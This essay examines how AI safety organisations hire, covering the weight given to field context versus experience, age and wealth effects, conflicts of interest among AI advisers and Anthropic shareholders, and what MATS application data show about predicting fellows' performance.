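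People pick up this sort of knowledge by working in or near an office, partly because officials rarely write it down. A staffer who did would embarrass her boss, and her notes would be out of date after the next election. MATS Research therefore recommends placing people in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks rather than giving them policy projects to do alone. Policy work also takes temperament, and employers wanted people who could build relationships with opponents, settle for part of what they had asked for and keep going when the process was maddening.

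AI safety context should be easier to learn by reading, because people in the field have been arguing in public for over fifteen years and anyone can look up why they rejected an idea. Gergő admits that organisations often haven't written down how they expect their work to reduce the risk, even for their own staff. Still, this public record suggests Ruth could learn about AI safety faster than her rival could learn about Whitehall.

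Some people in AI safety don't value time spent in government. A public health worker with more than twenty years' experience, mostly in government, reported in 2026 that several people had called former government employees too rigid and rule-bound for the field. The worker replied that public health staff constantly have to act on new problems without enough information or money, conditions that seem much like those in AI safety.

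A grantmaker in AI governance, who had also started young, has made a better argument for choosing young insiders. Critics had complained that the people who decide which policy groups get money have seldom done advocacy themselves. The grantmaker answered that advocacy teaches less than one might think, because results come slowly and advocates often can't tell whether a policy they won made a catastrophe less likely. Even after years in the job, advocates disagree strongly with one another about this.

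This is a fair point about the largest questions, but advocates get quick feedback on smaller ones. A lobbyist finds out within days whether a senator's office will return her calls, and within months whether her amendment survived. And if results come too slowly for advocates to learn which policies reduce the risk, they also come too slowly for grantmakers to learn it.

An organisation that needs political experience can bring in an outsider for a single project, rather than choose between an insider and an outsider for a permanent job. A commenter on Gergő's post described introducing lobbyists with twenty to forty years' experience to organisations that needed help with a particular policy. The lobbyists bring contacts and know-how, leave when the project ends, and don't need to have read AI safety books such as *Superintelligence*.

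Some government posts have requirements that neither context nor experience can replace. American federal agencies normally hire only citizens. A Canadian researcher would be ineligible for most of their jobs however well she knew Congress, though a think tank could hire her. Posts that involve classified material require a security clearance, such as the Developed Vetting that the UK AI Security Institute requires for its biology researchers. Other posts require a particular degree, often in law or public policy. These rules may help explain why the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey found it so hard to hire European citizens who knew about AI.

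### Is context standing in for trust?

If an able professional can learn enough context in a few weeks, an employer who rejects her for lacking it gives up years of experience to avoid a short period of training. Some employers may be making this mistake. Others may treat context as evidence of something harder to check, such as whether she shares their aims or would stay if offered a better-paid job.

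A commenter on Marais's post who works outside AI says he understands his company's product and knows everyone involved, but would probably leave for a better offer. He thinks a long history in the rationalist or effective altruist community makes it more likely that someone really believes in the work.

Employers do seem to use context in this way. In the 2026 interviews, five people involved in hiring described questions that were supposed to test an applicant's values but in practice tested which events she had attended, which programmes she had done and whether she used the right vocabulary. Gergő also conflates values and context. He thinks managers ask themselves how much they will have to argue with a candidate who just doesn't "get" some things. A candidate may not "get" something because nobody has explained it to her, or because she understands it and disagrees.

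Employers who use context to test for mission alignment make errors in both directions. Ruth is very worried about AI but would fail a quiz on the field's vocabulary. A man who mainly wants a job at a fashionable AI company could pass it after a weekend with Gergő's reading list. The more widely such lists circulate, the less an employer learns from finding that someone has read them. A long record in the community is harder to fake, but requiring one excludes nearly everybody over 40, since the community is young and most people that age were doing other work.

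David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety group, told Gergő that he doesn't mind whether applicants know the community's people, events or jargon. He does want them to take the risk from AI seriously, expect powerful AI fairly soon and have thought about both. Someone who understands that AI progress might suddenly speed up doesn't need to know that insiders call this "takeoff speed". Checking for this understanding takes an interviewer perhaps twenty minutes of conversation, and it would give Ruth a fair chance.

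It is still a demanding test of belief. An economist who thought powerful AI was thirty years away might fail it, even if she was the best person available to study AI's effects on wages. The commenter on Marais's post who would leave his job for a better one also wondered why organisations needed so much proof of commitment from a web designer or a human resources manager, who was unlikely to go on to build dangerous AI. The worry makes more sense for a researcher, because the skills that make models safer can also make them more capable.

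### Young and like-minded teams

Geoffrey Miller, an academic who comments on the forum, told Gergő that he had missed two reasons for the rejections. Miller wrote that young people in effective altruism often assume older people are closed-minded and hard to work with, and that applicants have to signal left-leaning politics and atheism, which have no logical connection to AI safety. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50 and helps experienced professionals enter the field, said this didn't match his experience. He had found people open to his ideas if he was open to theirs. But he agreed that organisations unaware of their own biases can end up hiring people very similar to their founders.

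The two men's experiences don't show how common age bias is. Sending employers matched applications that differed only in age would be a better test, though in such a small field they would soon notice. But a preference for context would put older applicants at a disadvantage even if nobody disliked them, because a 50-year-old had already been working for years when LessWrong launched, while a 26-year-old could have followed the debate since school.

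Like-minded colleagues may also be slower to notice their mistakes. CarlaZoeC argues in *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists* that a movement with such uncertain aims is bound to make errors, so it needs good ways to find and correct them, and that very strong agreement among its members could do harm in the long run. Someone who had spent sixteen years watching airlines hide near misses might ask a question about AI companies that no one else in the office had thought of.

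However, small organisations say they are too small to absorb disputes about basic aims. One manager who thinks the mission is silly does little damage in a company of 5,000, but in a charity of five she turns every plan into an argument about whether AI is dangerous at all. *Hiring non-EA talent pros and cons* warns against making outsiders the first hires at an organisation that plans to grow quickly. It also says that an event planner with ten years' experience brings suppliers, contacts and knowledge of the regulations, which a committed beginner would have to build up by trial and error.

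There is a little evidence on how outsiders perform. A commenter on *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to "intelligence" and "value alignment"* had wanted Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, to hire more experts from outside the movement. To support the case, the commenter listed every major problem the charity had run into and noted whether outside experts had helped. They had done better than effective altruists in some cases and worse in about as many others. This is one person's tally for one organisation, but it deserves some weight because the commenter had hoped it would favour outsiders.

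The small organisations' argument is good when the disagreement is about aims. A charity that exists to prevent AI catastrophes can reasonably turn down someone who thinks such catastrophes are science fiction. It has much less reason to turn down someone who accepts the danger but thinks the charity has chosen the wrong way to reduce it, because she may be right. Managers can easily confuse the two, especially if the only people who have challenged their strategy didn't believe in the problem.

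The argument also doesn't count against Ruth, who shares the charity's aims and lacks only the background reading. Her rival's advantage is that people at the charity already know him. Some employers told MATS Research that they would like four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a fellowship does. The charity would learn more from working with Ruth for a month than from asking her questions about takeoff speed, if she could get a month away from her job.

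## What part does wealth play?

Money affects who enters AI safety long before anyone makes a job offer, because somebody has to pay an applicant's bills while she studies, volunteers and goes to conferences. Applicants with enough savings can take that time off work. Money can also help rich people get public posts, and it gives many people already in the field a financial stake in the companies they are supposed to keep safe.

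### Who can afford to wait

Marais, the web designer who volunteered for two AI safety organisations, kept taking commercial projects to support herself, but treated them "like a side project" for six months. As a freelancer, she could do this without resigning, which most career changers can't. She had also heard rumours of exploitation. She wrote that people who are frightened of AI have to work for nothing before anyone will pay them, and that the field expects them to make sacrifices for the cause.

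Karen Maria Alston, another career changer, commented on Marais's post to ask whether the field was selecting people who could afford long periods of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of Alston's mentors was leaving because she had a family and needed an income. Marais replied that some of this selection might be appropriate in a field that relies on a small pool of donors, presumably because jobs there can disappear when a grant ends.

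The long wait is a poor test of temperament because lasting through it also takes money. A calm applicant with no savings has to give up after a few weeks, while a nervous one with rich parents can carry on for a year. An employer who sees only who is still applying can't tell whether they lasted because of courage or family money.

These accounts come from a few people who were frustrated enough to write them. It would be more informative to ask several hundred applicants about their savings when they start looking for work and check two years later who had found it.

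### What an attempt costs

Leaving a job to look for one in AI safety is a gamble. It makes sense when P × V is greater than C, where P is the chance of success, V is what success would be worth to the applicant, and C is the expected cost of trying. The hard part is estimating these three numbers.

Suppose Ruth resigns from the aviation regulator. She takes home £4,000 a month, her family spends all of it, and she is willing to use £24,000 of her savings, so she can search for six months. Suppose also that she has a 10% chance of an offer each month and that the new job would pay the same. Her chance of getting an offer within six months is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. On average she would search for 4.7 months and lose about £18,700 in pay.

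By then the regulator will have replaced her. If the search fails, she might have to take a job that pays £500 a month less and need three years to catch up, which would cost another £18,000. The search has a 53% chance of failing, so this adds about £9,600 and brings the expected cost to £28,300. Since her chance of success is 47%, the new job has to be worth at least £60,000 more to her than the old one (£28,300 divided by 0.47), or £12,000 a year over five years. Ruth should try only if she would accept a pay cut of that size to work on AI instead of aircraft.

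If her monthly chance were 5% instead of 10%, the figure would rise to about £26,000 a year. Ruth has little idea which is closer, because her chance depends on how many other people are applying and how good they are, and employers rarely share this information with applicants.

Savings also affect the chance of finding a job. Three people as able as Ruth, with the same monthly costs and the same 10% chance of finding a job each month, might have £12,000, £24,000 and £48,000 to spend. They could search for three, six and twelve months, so their chances of success would be 27%, 47% and 72%. The richest would be more than two and a half times as likely to find a job as the poorest, although an employer would rate all three equally.

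This probably exaggerates the advantage, because someone who doesn't suit one job is less likely to suit the next. If half of such applicants instead have a 20% chance each month and the other half have none, the richest applicant's chance falls from 72% to 47%, and the poorest's from 27% to 24%. Money still nearly doubles the chance of an offer, but it also lets people spend a year applying for jobs they were never going to get. After six months without an offer, the probability that Ruth was in the half with a chance would have dropped from 50% to 21%, and she would be wise to go back to regulation.

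Career advisers who encourage people like Ruth don't bear these costs. Whether the field gains from having more applicants depends on how much better the best ones are than the rest. If they are only slightly better, the 301st applicant for a post adds almost nothing, and her months without pay are mostly wasted. If a few people would each contribute as much as fifty others, finding one of them might justify hundreds of failed searches. Nobody has published the success rates and measures of applicants' quality that would show which is true.

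Ruth also contributes less than it seems. If the charity would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, she adds only the difference between them. And if she usually gives a tenth of her income to charity but stops while she is searching, the charities she supports lose that money whether or not she finds a job.

Grants and stipends reduce the problem, but mainly for people who have already made some progress into the field. MATS pays its fellows enough to live on, but it accepts few applicants. Those who have already done relevant research, often at their own expense, have an advantage. The program also usually requires fellows to move to Berkeley or London, which is difficult for a parent whatever the stipend. Marais said she would love to see opportunities that didn't involve relocating for months.

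A small grant during the search might help someone like Ruth more. £2,000 a month would halve what she takes from her savings and let her search for a year instead of six months. Her chance of success would rise from 47% to 72%, or from 37% to 47% on the more pessimistic assumption that half of applicants have no chance.

Mark Aiken, who was also taking courses and trying to enter the field, suggested that organisations offer more short contracts, for example to write a communications strategy or improve recruitment. The organisation would get useful work, and both sides would learn whether they suited each other. This seems better than volunteering, though organisations would need the money to pay for work they now get for free, such as a website redesign.

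### David Sacks

In December 2024 Donald Trump named the investor David Sacks White House AI and crypto czar, a new post, according to Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). Sacks had worked in Silicon Valley for more than 25 years, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). He was chief operating officer of PayPal, founded a social networking service in 2008, invested in Facebook and Airbnb, and co-founded the venture capital fund Craft Ventures in 2017. These roles gave him a lot of experience in building and backing technology companies, but not in AI research or regulation.

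Sacks joined as a special government employee, a temporary status with looser ethics rules and a limit of 130 days of work in any 365, about half of a normal working year. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), lawmakers pointed out that this status allowed him to remain a general partner at Craft while he advised the president. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he didn't work the days consecutively, so the post lasted until March 2026.

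He and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Fortune (2025). Axios (2025) reported that he was also selling his holdings in leading AI companies such as xAI and Meta.

The White House gave him waivers for some of the investments he kept, so that he could work on matters affecting them. The waiver quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* covered "any conflict of interest" in general policy on digital assets.

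The New York Times later found that Sacks had kept 449 AI-related investments and 20 in crypto, according to SFist's *Trump's SF AI and Crypto Czar David Sacks Apparently Enriching Himself* (2025). His disclosures listed many of the 449 as software or hardware businesses, but the companies advertised themselves as AI. The total is hard to interpret because software companies had good reason by 2025 to put "AI" in their marketing. Still, a policy that helped the whole industry would probably have helped many of these companies.

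In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and likened them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, a statement carried by the progressive news site Common Dreams, called on him to resign. Sacks answered that he had given up promising investments at a substantial cost, that the job had lost him money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, wrote that he had never seen Sacks "sharper or more necessary".

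Sacks and Clark could both be right about the money. Sacks could have lost a fortune on the shares he sold and still be in a position to raise the value of those he kept. The ethics office's approval shows that Sacks followed a procedure, but Clark objects that the procedure was too lenient.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NPR that he was less bothered by Sacks's conflicts of interest than by his judgement. He thought Sacks cared only about the industry's dominance and had done nothing to reduce the risks, an objection that does not depend on Sacks's investments.

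Sacks went on to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, where he said he could make recommendations on a wider range of technology, according to Reuters. The council's members include Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg. As of July 2026, Craft's investments included the defence contractor Anduril and Replit, which makes AI coding tools, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

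### Ian Hogarth

Ian Hogarth, the first chair of Britain's AI taskforce, had co-founded Songkick, which tells music fans about concerts, then backed more than 50 AI start-ups and become a partner at the investment firm Plural. But he had also studied machine learning at Cambridge and, since 2018, had co-written the State of AI Report, a widely read annual survey of the field. In April 2023 he published an essay in the Financial Times that argued for slowing the race towards what he called "God-like AI". Rishi Sunak's government appointed him two months later.

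Hogarth had a stake in Anthropic, whose models the taskforce would want to test. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built such models, though he stayed at Plural. This was a simpler remedy than Sacks's mixture of sales and waivers, partly because Hogarth's job was narrower. The taskforce studied a few companies' models, so it was fairly clear which shares created a conflict of interest. Sacks advised on policy for an entire industry, and his advice could affect the value of almost any technology investment.

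Hogarth's supporters thought he understood both the research and the people who ran the companies. His critics, some of whom Politico quoted in September 2023, worried that he and others close to effective altruism would lead the government to focus on distant catastrophes and neglect harms AI was already causing. Some also disliked that people with ties to AI companies were shaping the government's plans for those companies.

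Sacks's wealth seems to have mattered mainly because it brought him close to Trump, although without a reputation in technology he would have been one donor among many. Someone who had held his job at PayPal on an ordinary salary and never become rich would know as much about running a technology company. But she wouldn't have spent years choosing which start-ups to fund, and she would have been much less likely to know Trump, for whom Sacks hosted a fundraiser in San Francisco in June 2024.

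Hogarth's case for the job depended less on his money. Someone who wasn't rich could have written the reports and the essay, and officials could have judged that work by reading it. Investing probably helped him write them, though, since founders looking for money tell investors things they don't tell civil servants.

A fortune made by investing is weak evidence of good judgement about AI risk. One early stake in a company like Facebook can cover the losses from fifty bad investments, and picking companies that will grow doesn't require knowing which AI models are dangerous. Wealth does have one advantage in a public post. Someone who has sold the relevant shares and doesn't need another job has less reason than an official on a normal salary to please a future employer. Hogarth came closer to that position than Sacks, who kept hundreds of investments.

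### Shares in AI companies

Many people who never expected to be rich now face a similar conflict because of Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community and that many were effective altruists. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Some people who joined to make AI safe are now millionaires or billionaires because investors expect the company to sell a great deal of AI.

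The same day, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead. The charge of closeness to AI companies is partly about money. Selling shares would not answer the other charge, which is about beliefs.

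Effective altruists at Anthropic now have a lot of money to give away. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, reports that the company encourages new employees to commit part of their shares to charity, and that some have suggested they will give to groups linked to effective altruism. Some of those groups assess or criticise AI companies, including Anthropic.

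A forum post, *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, describes how donations from Anthropic employees could distort the field without anyone behaving badly. ("Moloch" is rationalist slang for a bad outcome that a system produces although nobody in it wants it.) Groups that test models or do research Anthropic can use are well placed to receive these donations, unlike groups that want the company to stop, such as the campaign PauseAI. No donor has to threaten anyone, because a director planning next year's budget can work out which report would upset the group's funders.

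Individual employees have a more direct conflict of interest. A safety researcher with $2 million in Anthropic shares would lose $1 million if a pause in development halved the share price. Carlsmith, the philosopher who went to Anthropic to work on Claude's character, said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares fall. He admitted that his incentives might still be distorted.

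One reader of his post on LessWrong replied that a man whose shares could sway his judgement was probably wrong for the job anyway. Another answered that the danger would rarely be obvious, and that even honourable people find excuses when the evidence is ambiguous. The second reader has the better argument, because evidence about AI risk is usually ambiguous. Someone who would resign if a model were clearly about to kill people might still persuade himself that a worrying test result was a fluke.

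The best reply to Williams is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), which appeared a month earlier and answers a cruder accusation, that AI companies talk about extinction to raise their share prices or win favourable regulation. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or higher. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed and before he worked in technology.

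People have also risked or given up money over AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions.

This is strong evidence that shares didn't create the fear of AI. It is weaker evidence against Williams, who doubts the movement can stop the companies. An employee can sincerely believe AI might kill everyone and also believe Anthropic should keep building it, because someone more careless would otherwise get there first. Owning shares makes the second belief more comfortable. Kokotajlo and Coxon show that money doesn't sway everybody, but people who stayed for the money don't announce it. Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun, the one of AI's three "godfathers" who isn't worried, runs an AI company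 worth $3 billion. If money affects people's views on AI, it seems more likely to make them complacent than alarmed.

Many people in AI safety criticise Anthropic. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the share sale, and Coxon spoke to them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A statement on the risks it is taking has more than 1,000 signatories. But criticism from people without Anthropic shares or donations is weak evidence of how those things affect the people who have them.

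Defenders of effective altruism also say that it is much broader than AI. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says global health and development have received much more of the movement's money than AI for many years. That is a good answer to the claim that the whole movement depends on Anthropic, but it may become less true as the company's employees start giving their shares away.

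Refusing to hire anyone with shares in AI companies would be a mistake, since many of the people who know AI models best have worked for the companies that make them. Suppose an Anthropic engineer with $5 million in shares applies to a government institute that tests AI models. The institute could ask her to sell, which is easier now that the shares trade publicly, and keep her away from tests of Anthropic's models until she does. Selling might make her miss a large gain, which is roughly what Sacks complained about, and some good applicants will refuse.

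Charities could ask for several years' money upfront, in cash, so that a critical report wouldn't cost them next year's budget. Donors may not agree, since most like to see results before they give again. Selling shares also doesn't end friendships, so an engineer who has sold everything may still find it hard to write a damning report on a model her former team spent two years building.

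## Which qualifications predict good work?

Nobody seems to have compared how well credentials, wealth, domain experience and context predict good work in AI safety. The closest evidence is a set of 31 analyses of MATS applicants from May 2026, which compares applicants' information with their later ratings from mentors. The analyses cover fellows, mostly in technical research, rather than employees, and don't include wealth.

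The analyses in MATS (2026) have no named author and are on a different website from the fellowship's, but MATS staff almost certainly produced them. They use private application records and mentors' ratings, and they make recommendations for the next round of selection. One also mentions a "Sanyu-side" step in sorting the references, and Sanyu Rajakumar runs the application process, according to the MATS staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar*. Remarks about saving things to "project memory" suggest an AI agent did part of the work. Several written summaries contradict the figures they summarise, so the figures deserve more trust.

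### How MATS picks and rates its fellows

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. In the first stage, they described their background and motivation and chose research areas. A language model rejected those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991. In the second stage, a language model scored their materials against a rubric, and 804 people advanced. In the third, they applied to particular mentors, who ranked the 189 people they wanted, often after an interview or a test. MATS offered places to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

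Mentors hadn't yet rated these fellows when MATS did the analysis, because the programme was only just starting. The evidence on performance comes from the previous three programmes (numbers 7, 8 and 9). Mentors rated each fellow on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. The overall rating is the average of the four, on a scale of roughly one to ten.

Only half of a fellow's rating is for skill. A fellow who gets 9 for both kinds of skill and 5 for the other two measures averages 7, and so does one who gets 5 for both kinds of skill and 9 for the other two. Because the average weights skill and context equally, an employer can't use it to learn whether skill matters more.

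Such lopsided marks are probably rare. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four marks. MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a mentor who admires a fellow's experiments also gives her higher marks for everything else. But the marks may also rise together because good researchers learn about AI safety quickly.

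MATS also scores fellows' research separately, and these scores hardly agree with the mentors' ratings. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* gives correlations between the two of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 for the three programmes. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures always rise together, and 0 that knowing one doesn't help you guess the other.) The research scores may capture something else valuable, such as how much a project would reduce the risk from AI. Still, when two measures of good work agree this little, it's risky to judge a selection process by either of them.

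Mentors' average rating of fellows has barely moved, at 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 in the three programmes, according to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* A commenter speaking for the fellowship in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* had said that mentors' ratings and coding scores were consistently increasing, but the ratings didn't increase in programme 8. Fellows may still be getting better, because mentors probably compare each fellow with other recent fellows, and the average could stay flat if everyone improved together.

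### The coding test

Applicants to MATS programmes 7, 8 and 9 took an online coding test from CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines whether applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, and whether they then did better.

Successful applicants tended to score higher on MATS's coding test than unsuccessful ones. MATS measures this with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A useless test would have an AUC of 0.5, and a test that separated the two groups perfectly would have an AUC of 1. The coding test's AUCs were 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78 in three samples of between 499 and 924 applicants, which are large enough to rule out luck.

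Among admitted MATS fellows, coding test scores showed little relationship with mentor ratings. The three correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, each based on between 57 and 71 fellows. In groups that small, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.2 in either direction. Pooling the three gives about −0.09, with a plausible range from −0.23 to 0.05. MATS concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

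That goes further than the figures support, because mentors only rate people who got in. Suppose coding and research ideas are each marked out of 10 and matter equally to the work, and a programme takes people whose marks add up to 14. One fellow has 9 for coding and 5 for ideas, and another has 5 and 9. They do equally good work, so coding scores don't predict which fellows do better. But an applicant with 2 for coding and 5 for ideas would have struggled, and the coding test helped to keep him out.

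Researchers call this problem range restriction, and it has confused arguments about university admissions for years. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) simulates graduate admissions and finds that the correlation between test scores and later performance can depend as much on how the university selected its students as on whether the tested ability matters.

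MATS's figures are therefore a good reason to ignore small differences in coding score between otherwise strong applicants, but not to admit people who can't code.

Coding test scores also correlated negatively with marks for mission alignment (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), whereas their correlations with research execution were all close to zero. MATS dismisses the individual correlations as small and inconsistent, but the three for mission alignment have the same sign, and the first two are larger than chance would usually produce. Perhaps excellent programmers are more likely to come for an interesting job than out of fear of AI. Or MATS may have accepted weak programmers only when something else about them stood out, often their commitment. In that case, the pattern would result from selection and wouldn't be evidence about programmers in general.

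MATS still uses coding tests. A fellow who joined the OpenAI team's group in autumn 2026 describes the new version in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*. It took about an hour and a half and involved writing ways to assess a language model's output. The fellow scored 435 out of 600, which seemed to be near the bottom. Their CV showed no machine learning experience but included three research papers in mathematics and automated planning. Eight of the nine groups they applied to rejected them. For the programme starting in January 2027, MATS has lengthened the coding assessment to between three and five hours and added a 20-minute reasoning test.

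### How much an application can predict

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding test with all the other application data available. For programme 7, the data were the coding score, level of education, and the number of skills and topics the applicant knew at different depths. Programmes 8 and 9 also had reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. Together, these features explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings for programme 7, 34% for programme 8 and 26% for programme 9. MATS's summary gives the figure as under 25%, which is wrong for programmes 8 and 9.

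Percentages of variation are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them into a bet. Take two fellows, predict their ratings from their applications, and bet that the one with the better prediction will get the higher rating. If r is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, which is the square root of the share explained, and both follow a bell curve, the chance of winning is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

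For programme 8, r is the square root of 0.34, or 0.58, which gives about a 70% chance of picking the better of two applicants. For the other two, the chance is 59% and 67%. Picking at random would be right half the time, so even in the best year, a complete application took an employer less than halfway from guessing to certainty.

The true chances may well be lower, because with enough predictors and few enough people, some predictors will fit the ratings by luck. Among 57 people, five columns of random numbers would "explain" 9% of the variation on average, which is more than MATS's real predictors explained in programme 7. The table shows the figures after a standard adjustment for this, assuming MATS used five predictors for programme 7 and nine for the others.

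| Programme | Fellows | Variation explained | Chance of picking the higher-rated of two | What random numbers would explain | Chance after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% | 59% | 9% | 50% |
| 8 | 67 | 34% | 70% | 14% | 66% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% | 67% | 17% | 61% |

Most of the predictive power that remains after adjustment seems to come from the reviewers' scores. According to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the reviewers' four scores alone explained 16% of the variation in programme 8 and 18% in programme 9, or about 12% in each after the same adjustment. Counts of skills that a language model extracted from CVs explained 5% and 6%, hardly more than random numbers would. A long list of skills on a CV therefore looks like poor evidence of future good work, though MATS warns that the counts were a simplified version of the marking scheme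 it used in 2026, so the comparison is unfair to the full scheme.

Other problems make the estimates too low. If half of the variation in ratings comes from how generous or harsh mentors are, applications can explain at most the other half, and reviewers who explained 12% of that variation would be explaining 24% of the real differences between fellows. Range restriction also lowers the estimates, because the applicants whom any sensible process would reject never got a rating, and an application probably separates them from the fellows much better than it separates one fellow from another.

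The predictions look better partly because reviewers and mentors both rated mission alignment. One of the reviewers' scores was for motivation to work on AI safety, and a quarter of the mentor's rating was for much the same thing. A reviewer and a mentor who both favor people who share their worries will agree, whether or not those people do good research.

An outside test avoids that circularity. A group of mentors run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI within MATS gave some applicants a five-hour engineering exercise that it had designed independently. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares 87 applicants' results with their overall marks from MATS's second stage and finds a correlation of 0.05. The mark was no use for ranking these strong candidates, but it might still be good at identifying weaker ones, since all 87 had already done well to get that far.

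MATS itself draws roughly this conclusion and calls fine ranking among the top fifth "largely guesswork". If that is right, an employer with 20 good applicants for one job could pick at random from the best five and lose very little.

### Degrees, papers, referees and time in the field

MATS tested education as a predictor of ratings in all three programmes and found no application feature that predicted them strongly in every one. This is some evidence against requiring a PhD for this kind of fellowship, but it is weak. Samples of 55 to 67 people could easily miss a moderate benefit, and a doctorate may matter more for leading a research team than for working under a mentor for twelve weeks.

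Applicants have been getting more qualified. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows the share with only a bachelor's degree falling from 44% in programme 6 to 35% in programme 9, although its text says that share grew. The share with doctorates rose from 20% to 28% over the same period. The figure for doctorates in summer 2026 is only 8%, but the categories for that year add up to 75%, so the drop probably has more to do with the form than with the applicants.

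Earlier publications look more useful. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tries to predict which fellows would publish something after the programme, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78. In programmes 8 and 9, the reviewers' score for publication record contributed most to the predictions. However, MATS tested the predictions on the same fellows it had used to make them, which makes them look more accurate than they are, and only 13 of the 87 fellows in programme 9 had published anything yet. It is also unsurprising that people who have written papers go on to write more. An employer who wants papers should look for applicants who have published, but a publication record is much less directly linked to work such as building tests of new models that the employer keeps secret.

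Managers say that they trust a recommendation from someone they know more than anything else, and MATS's mentors behaved as if they agreed. Each applicant could name two referees. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*

The difference in performance was much smaller. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in programme 9, the only one with the necessary data, the 32 fellows with an AI safety referee had an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the 54 without. A gap of that size could easily be luck. Ratings in that programme typically differed from the average by about one mark, so a fellow with an AI safety referee would be rated higher than one without about 58% of the time. Adding the referee's type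 to the reviewers' scores didn't improve MATS's predictions.

Fellows with a referee from academic AI research scored 0.49 marks lower than the others. Mentors may have been readier to take people with academic connections and let in some who were weaker in other ways, like the imaginary employer who set a lower pass mark for people with PhDs. The gap therefore doesn't show that professors recommend bad researchers. MATS also compared eight types of referee, and one gap of this size isn't very surprising among that many comparisons.

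None of this tests recommendations properly, because it records where a referee works but not what the referee wrote, so a lukewarm letter from Anthropic counts the same as a glowing one. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes 14 applicants who had trained with Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the inner workings of models. All 14 failed MATS's second stage, but 57% of them still ended up on a mentor's list, mostly through Nanda's own separate process. Nanda had seen them work, while the language model had only read their applications. He may have judged them more accurately, or he may have favored people he already knew, and their ratings would help to show which.

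In *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, MATS also looked at how involved applicants already were in AI safety, which is about as close as its data come to measuring context. The number of kinds of activity an applicant had taken part in, such as courses and research programmes, barely predicted whether mentors ranked them (AUC 0.53). The number of years they had been involved was a slightly better predictor (0.60). MATS suggests that counting kinds of activity makes someone with one serious project look the same as someone with three superficial ones.

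A question that asked applicants to put AI risks in order predicted mentors' rankings better still. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the fifth whose answers were closest to MATS's reference order, and 3.8% in the fifth whose answers were furthest from it. Like some employers' interview questions, this one measures both knowledge of the field and agreement with the organization's views. The question was new in summer 2026, so nobody knows yet whether the people who agreed with MATS do better research.

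Applicants who had applied before also did better. Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Presumably some had improved, and others with poor chances hadn't reapplied. But reapplying takes time that not everyone has. The fellow who scored 435 on the coding test spent 35 to 40 hours on a single application.

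### Research on other jobs

Psychologists have studied for decades which hiring methods predict job performance, usually as rated by supervisors. In 2022, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues) reanalysed the main results and concluded that most methods predict performance less well than psychologists had believed.

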